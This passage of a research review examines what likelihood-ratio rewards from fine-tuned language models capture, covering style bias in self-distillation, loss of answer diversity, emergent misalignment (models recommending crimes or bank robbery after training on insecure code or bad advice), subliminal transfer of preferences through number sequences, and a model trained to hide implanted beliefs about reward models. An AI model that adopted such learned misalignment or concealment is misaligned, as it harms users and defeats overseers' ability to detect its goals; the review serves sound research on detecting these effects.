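| 8 billion | 0.56 | 0.05 | 11 |

The figures come from only ten problems, but a separate measurement gives a similar result. In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that the average size of the log ratio was 0.263 for style tokens and 0.083 for task tokens, again in mathematics. They conclude that most of the signal falls on style. The averages alone don't establish this, because each group's share of the signal also depends on how many tokens it contains. Style tokens supply more than half of the combined signal only if they make up at least 24% of the two groups.

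The label "style" is also debatable for words that direct the reasoning. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) reports strongly negative rewards for deliberation tokens and strongly positive ones for shortcut tokens. This is expected from a model that can already see the solution, since it has no need to hesitate or look for alternatives. A model without the solution may need to do both. The reward can therefore teach it to write as though it already knew the answer.

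Pan and colleagues trained models on mathematics with four earlier self-distillation methods. In each case, responses became shorter and accuracy later stalled or declined. With the method of Hübotter and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.3%, compared with 76.6% before training and 78.6% with GRPO. On science questions, shorter answers had accompanied better results. Some of the long answers to those questions were mostly repetition, whereas competition problems may need more of the working.

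Zhao and colleagues reduce the influence of style by capping how much any one word can contribute to the loss, which prevented a collapse in the smallest model's accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation*, have a model rewrite reference answers as training data. They found that the tokens to which the base model assigns low probability include both useful corrections and imitated style, and they use the base model's confidence to filter out the imitated style.

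Pan and colleagues address the cause more directly by changing the reference. They show the model a correct solution and, separately, a wrong one in exactly the same format, and use

log π(token | correct solution shown) − log π(token | wrong solution shown)

Suppose a correct solution and a wrong one both raise the probability of "Therefore" from 0.1 to 0.3. The correct solution also raises the probability of the right number from 0.5 to 0.9, while the wrong one lowers it to 0.2. The ordinary log ratio gives "Therefore" a reward of 1.10 and the number 0.59. With the wrong solution as the reference, "Therefore" gets ln(0.3/0.3) = 0 and the number gets ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50. The wrong solution provides the comparison that demonstrations lack, much as a rejected answer does in preference training.

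The subtraction narrowed the gap between style and task tokens but did not close it. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 74.8% to 78.4% in mathematics and from 61.5% to 68.2% on logic puzzles. The 74.8% was below the 75.5% that the model had scored before training. GRPO scored 77.0% in mathematics and 63.1% on the puzzles. However, Pan and colleagues used a correctness check to decide whether to make an answer's tokens more or less likely, and used the ratio only to adjust the size of the change. They also needed the check to find wrong solutions. Their result shows that a cleaner ratio helps, but not that it could replace the check.

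### Correct answers that don't resemble the demonstration

A demonstration usually shows one of several good ways to answer. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show that self-distillation can favour that way even when others are equally correct. If β is the weight of an additional KL penalty, the best model is proportional to

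π_0(y|x) · exp( average over demonstrations of log[π_0(y|x, c) / π_0(y|x)] / (1 + β) )

where π_0 is the model before training. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and average log ratios of 1.0 and 0.3, because most demonstrations resemble the first. With β equal to zero, the first becomes 2 · exp(0.7), or about four times, as likely as the second. A reward for correctness alone would leave it twice as likely.

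They tested this on science questions, using the model's own correct answers as demonstrations. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer and the share of questions for which at least one of 16 answers was correct:

| Model | Training | One answer | Any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
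| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

The self-distilled models were more often right on the first attempt but gained less from trying again. To test whether they had lost variety in more than wording, Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a task in which a model had to find a path through a network. Each route passed through a different category of words, such as birds or fruits, so the researchers could count the strategies a model used. The self-distilled models used the fewest and failed on networks where the easy routes were blocked.

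More varied writers weaken the style reward in an ordinary SFT model, but using other models' demonstrations, with several different solutions to each problem, did not stop self-distillation from narrowing the choice of routes. The demonstrators' intent in this task was to reach the target, and the route was incidental. The reward made the model better at reaching the target, but it also taught the model to prefer some routes for no reason related to that goal.

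## Whether fine-tuning picks up the aim behind the demonstrations

When fine-tuning changes what a model writes, it also changes the likelihood-ratio reward, even on subjects that the demonstrations never mention. For example, fine-tuning on bad programming answers can make a model recommend crimes, and the likelihood ratio then rewards that advice too. Experiments of this kind can show whether the reward contains an aim that the demonstrators did not state, but not whether the aim or the style decides which of two answers scores higher.

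Changes in behaviour translate directly into rewards. Suppose a base model gives a harmful answer to some question 1% of the time and its fine-tuned version does so 20% of the time. As a group, the harmful answers have a log ratio of ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. Individual harmful answers can score higher or lower, but at least one must score at least that high.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter chat model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. On prompts outside these subjects, the copies gave harmful answers 27 to 35% of the time. For a separate set of prompts, each with a fixed harmful answer and a fixed harmless one, they calculated which answer's average log probability per token had risen more after fine-tuning. That rise is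 the likelihood-ratio reward divided by the answer's length.

The harmful answer gained more in 50 of 50 pairs for the medical and financial models and in 49 of 50 for the sports model. On ten further pairs, it gained more in nine for each model, by an average of 0.29 per token, which would be a 29-unit gap between two 100-token answers. The medical model wrote both answers in every pair, so a difference in authorship can't explain the gap. But the researchers also selected the pairs from that model's output, which may have made the result cleaner than it would be on other text.

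Fine-tuning of this kind also changes style. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a misaligned Qwen model with its base and found differences that included harmful advice and much shorter responses. A likelihood ratio between the two models would reward both changes.

### Harmful answers from insecure code

Researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate because Betley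 and colleagues had picked the eight questions for showing interesting behaviour.

They also ran two controls. One model trained on secure code, and the other trained on nearly the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for a security class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither control produced the effect, so the wording of the code cannot by itself explain the broad change. One interpretation is that fine-tuning picked up an implied aim, since giving insecure code to an unsuspecting user suggests malice or carelessness, while giving it to a class suggests a wish to teach.

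*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) also controlled for style, by having GPT-4o write both correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every field, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions. Since GPT-4o wrote both sets, the difference in behaviour probably came from the content of the answers.

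### An inferred aim or a surprising answer

The security-class control has another possible explanation. Suppose a base model includes a certain vulnerability 2% of the time when a user asks for a program, and 50% of the time when a user asks for an example of insecure code. If fine-tuning raises both rates to 90%, the log ratios are ln(0.9/0.02) = 3.8 and ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.6. Training has to change the model much more in the first case, and more of that change may spread to other questions.

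*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. During fine-tuning, the researchers began each conversation with an instruction that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then removed the instruction for testing. Models trained with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code but became much less misaligned elsewhere. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in code also worked, while a similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. They also suggest that it explains away the malice the answers would otherwise imply, and their experiments don't separate the two accounts.

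The same method works on style. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish mathematics answers written in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training data included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new prompts in English but still often used capitals. Developers might therefore keep a habit out of a likelihood ratio by requesting it during fine-tuning and leaving the request out when they score answers. They would first have to notice the habit, and the request can also weaken the learning of other habits, as the Spanish instruction did with capitals.

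Another of their experiments shows that if a model infers an aim, it can infer the wrong one. They fine-tuned models on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models became misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. A likelihood ratio computed from the misaligned models would reward some harmful answers, even though nothing in the demonstrations suggested that anyone wanted them.

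### Personas

Such mistakes may happen because fine-tuning changes which kind of speaker the model imitates. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Nadaf studied a similar structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before it was fine-tuned on bad advice. The model processed the same response twice, with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless in one case and cautious in the other. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description. These differences were similar across four fields, including code, and about 82% of what they shared lay outside the directions that separate styles such as formal and casual.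 Blocking the reckless-versus-cautious directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

This is evidence that the broad change is mostly not in tone or formatting. But a persona is broader than an aim. A reckless adviser, a careless programmer and a saboteur might write similar answers for different reasons, so a model that learns a persona from those answers may acquire traits the actual writer lacked.

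Nadaf's results also weaken the case that the implied aim makes a large difference. He compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code framed as educational, measuring how much each would raise the log probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The insecure version had the larger effect in 69% of 75 prompt groups. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions had in common, and a first step on harmless chat had a larger effect than either.

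After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time. The rate was 4.5 to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version (insecure code for a security class), so Betley and colleagues' result did not hold for this smaller model. Both kinds of training raised the average log probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, so even a likelihood ratio learned from the educational version would have favoured misaligned answers on average.

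### Which models generalise this way, and when

Larger models seem more likely to pick up unintended aims from fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models did in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after training on insecure code in four large models, including GPT-4.1 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most tests of likelihood-ratio rewards use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they may miss unintended aims that larger models would pick up. Small models can be affected too, as Haseeb and Tahir's 3-billion-parameter model was by harmful medical advice.

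The order in which a model picks up a skill and its side effects during training affects the choice of reference model. On average, Schreiber and Goldstein's models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill at the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. In one run, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned 96.6% of the skill by step 24 of 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned. Dense-Path REINFORCE uses a checkpoint saved halfway through training as its reference. With such a reference for the Qwen run, the ratio would probably lose most of its reward for the skill, but it would still reward all of the detectable misalignment, a side effect that appeared later.

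The effect is also fragile. Wang and colleagues used 200 benign examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the shifts were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and concluded that they may partly reflect dataset artifacts and evaluation choices. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause of such broad generalisation as an open question, because each explanation rests on different data, models and training methods.

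### Preferences carried by numbers

Emergent misalignment comes from demonstrations with bad content. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that demonstrations can also transmit a preference unrelated to their content, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tune a student model on them without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat" or writes something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

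In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of a 7-billion-parameter student model's answers that mentioned wolves reached 50.4%, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. As a group, the answers that mentioned wolves have a log ratio of ln(0.504/0.089), or about 1.7. The reward would favour such answers even though readers could not have found any reference to wolves in the demonstrations.

The transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that this is because the instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, in a way that depends on the teacher's network. A student that starts from the same network can reproduce those numbers by acquiring the same bias, while a different network would reproduce them through other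 changes. Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, which suggests that it lies in the exact choice of tokens.

Most of the signal comes from a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal depends on rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and that excluding those positions from training removes most of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much a biased instruction changed the log probability of each token in the teacher's output. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total change in sequences from an owl-loving teacher and 71% in sequences from a malicious one.

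Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also largely disappeared when the instruction before the conversation differed between training and testing. Cloud and colleagues had also seen the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains those results.

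For likelihood-ratio rewards, this risk is greatest when a model learns from text written by a copy of itself, as in some forms of self-distillation. Demonstrations by people, or by a model from another family, should not transmit traits this way. In both cases, the signal is a pattern in the wording, so it counts as a stylistic artifact, but it can change answers about something that looks like a value and may not be one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student that names owls may have acquired the teacher's preference for owls or only the concept of owls. The result with the ten implanted words about authority is ambiguous in the same way.

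Subliminal learning might also explain some emergent misalignment, since Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers that GPT-4o had written. But their reinforcement learning experiments suggest it isn't the whole explanation. They gave a reasoning model only a score for each of its own answers, with higher scores for incorrect advice. The model still became broadly misaligned, even though no teacher had written text that could carry a hidden trait.

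### Neutral feedback from four countries

If a model can acquire preferences from numbers, ordinary feedback might pass on the opinions of the people who gave it. Researchers at Stanford tested this in a small exploratory experiment with raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. After filtering out conversations about politics and values, they used DPO to train four copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on about 600 preference pairs from one country.

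The style changed only slightly. The American copy used more colons and a somewhat more varied vocabulary than the British copy, which used more question marks. A classifier identified which of the two copies had written a text with only 52.7% accuracy, about the same as guessing. On 2,556 survey questions about subjects such as religion and the environment, no copy's answers matched those of its own country's public reliably better than the other copies' answers did.

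So the likelihood ratios from these models would contain weak traces of punctuation habits and no detectable national opinions. The opinions may be undetectable because neutral conversations contain little about topics such as climate policy. But the model and datasets were very small, and the training used preferences rather than demonstrations, so the result is weak evidence about what a large model would learn from thousands of demonstrations.

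### Recovering a known objective

Researchers can also train a model towards an objective they have chosen and then try to recover it from the model. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this with models of 70 million and 410 million parameters that they had trained by reinforcement learning to avoid toxic language. They fitted a new reward to score the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the toxic ones from the model before this training. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

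The pairs already separated toxic text from non-toxic text, so the researchers had supplied much of the answer. But accuracy also depended on the original training, and fell to about 50% for the smaller model when that training had gone badly. The good rewards passed simple versions of the rewording and substance tests too. Changing a sentence's structure usually didn't change the sign of its reward, while adding toxic words made the reward negative.

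A simpler experiment used sentences that ended in a toxic or non-toxic adjective. The reward recovered from non-toxic examples alone had a precision of 0.64, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so these examples revealed part of the objective. Adding toxic examples raised the precision to as much as 0.74. The recovered reward was not unique, however. Eight of the rewards fitted to the smaller model performed similarly well but gave the same sentences very different scores.

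In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tested in how much detail an objective can be recovered. They trained three models of 70 to 160 million parameters to write positive film reviews. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple predictors, to estimate each word's rating from the model's internal activity.

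The probes got the sign right for 76 to 82% of positive words and 84 to 92% of negative ones. They ordered the words by rating poorly, with a Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) between 0.02 and 0.09. One probe rated "precious" at −0.81, when its true rating was 2.7. Errors were largest for words the model seldom wrote, so the models may never have learned those ratings.

On models trained with DPO to be helpful or toxic, the probes only had to classify text as positive or negative, and they were right at least 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model had rewritten the test passages to be clearly good or bad, and a probe might separate such passages just as well using a model that had never received the feedback.

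*Diff Mining* is closer to a likelihood-ratio reward than these two studies are, because it uses logit differences directly instead of fitting a new reward or a probe to the trained model. Its largest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 implanted beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as recipes that include chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. On unrelated web text, the tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised most often still included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. The tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

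The tokens identify a subject more clearly than an aim. The belief about Kotlin was that reward models penalise one feature of the language, but the word "Kotlin" doesn't show which feature or whether the model should use it. The method also picks up formatting. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one of the five groups of raised tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.
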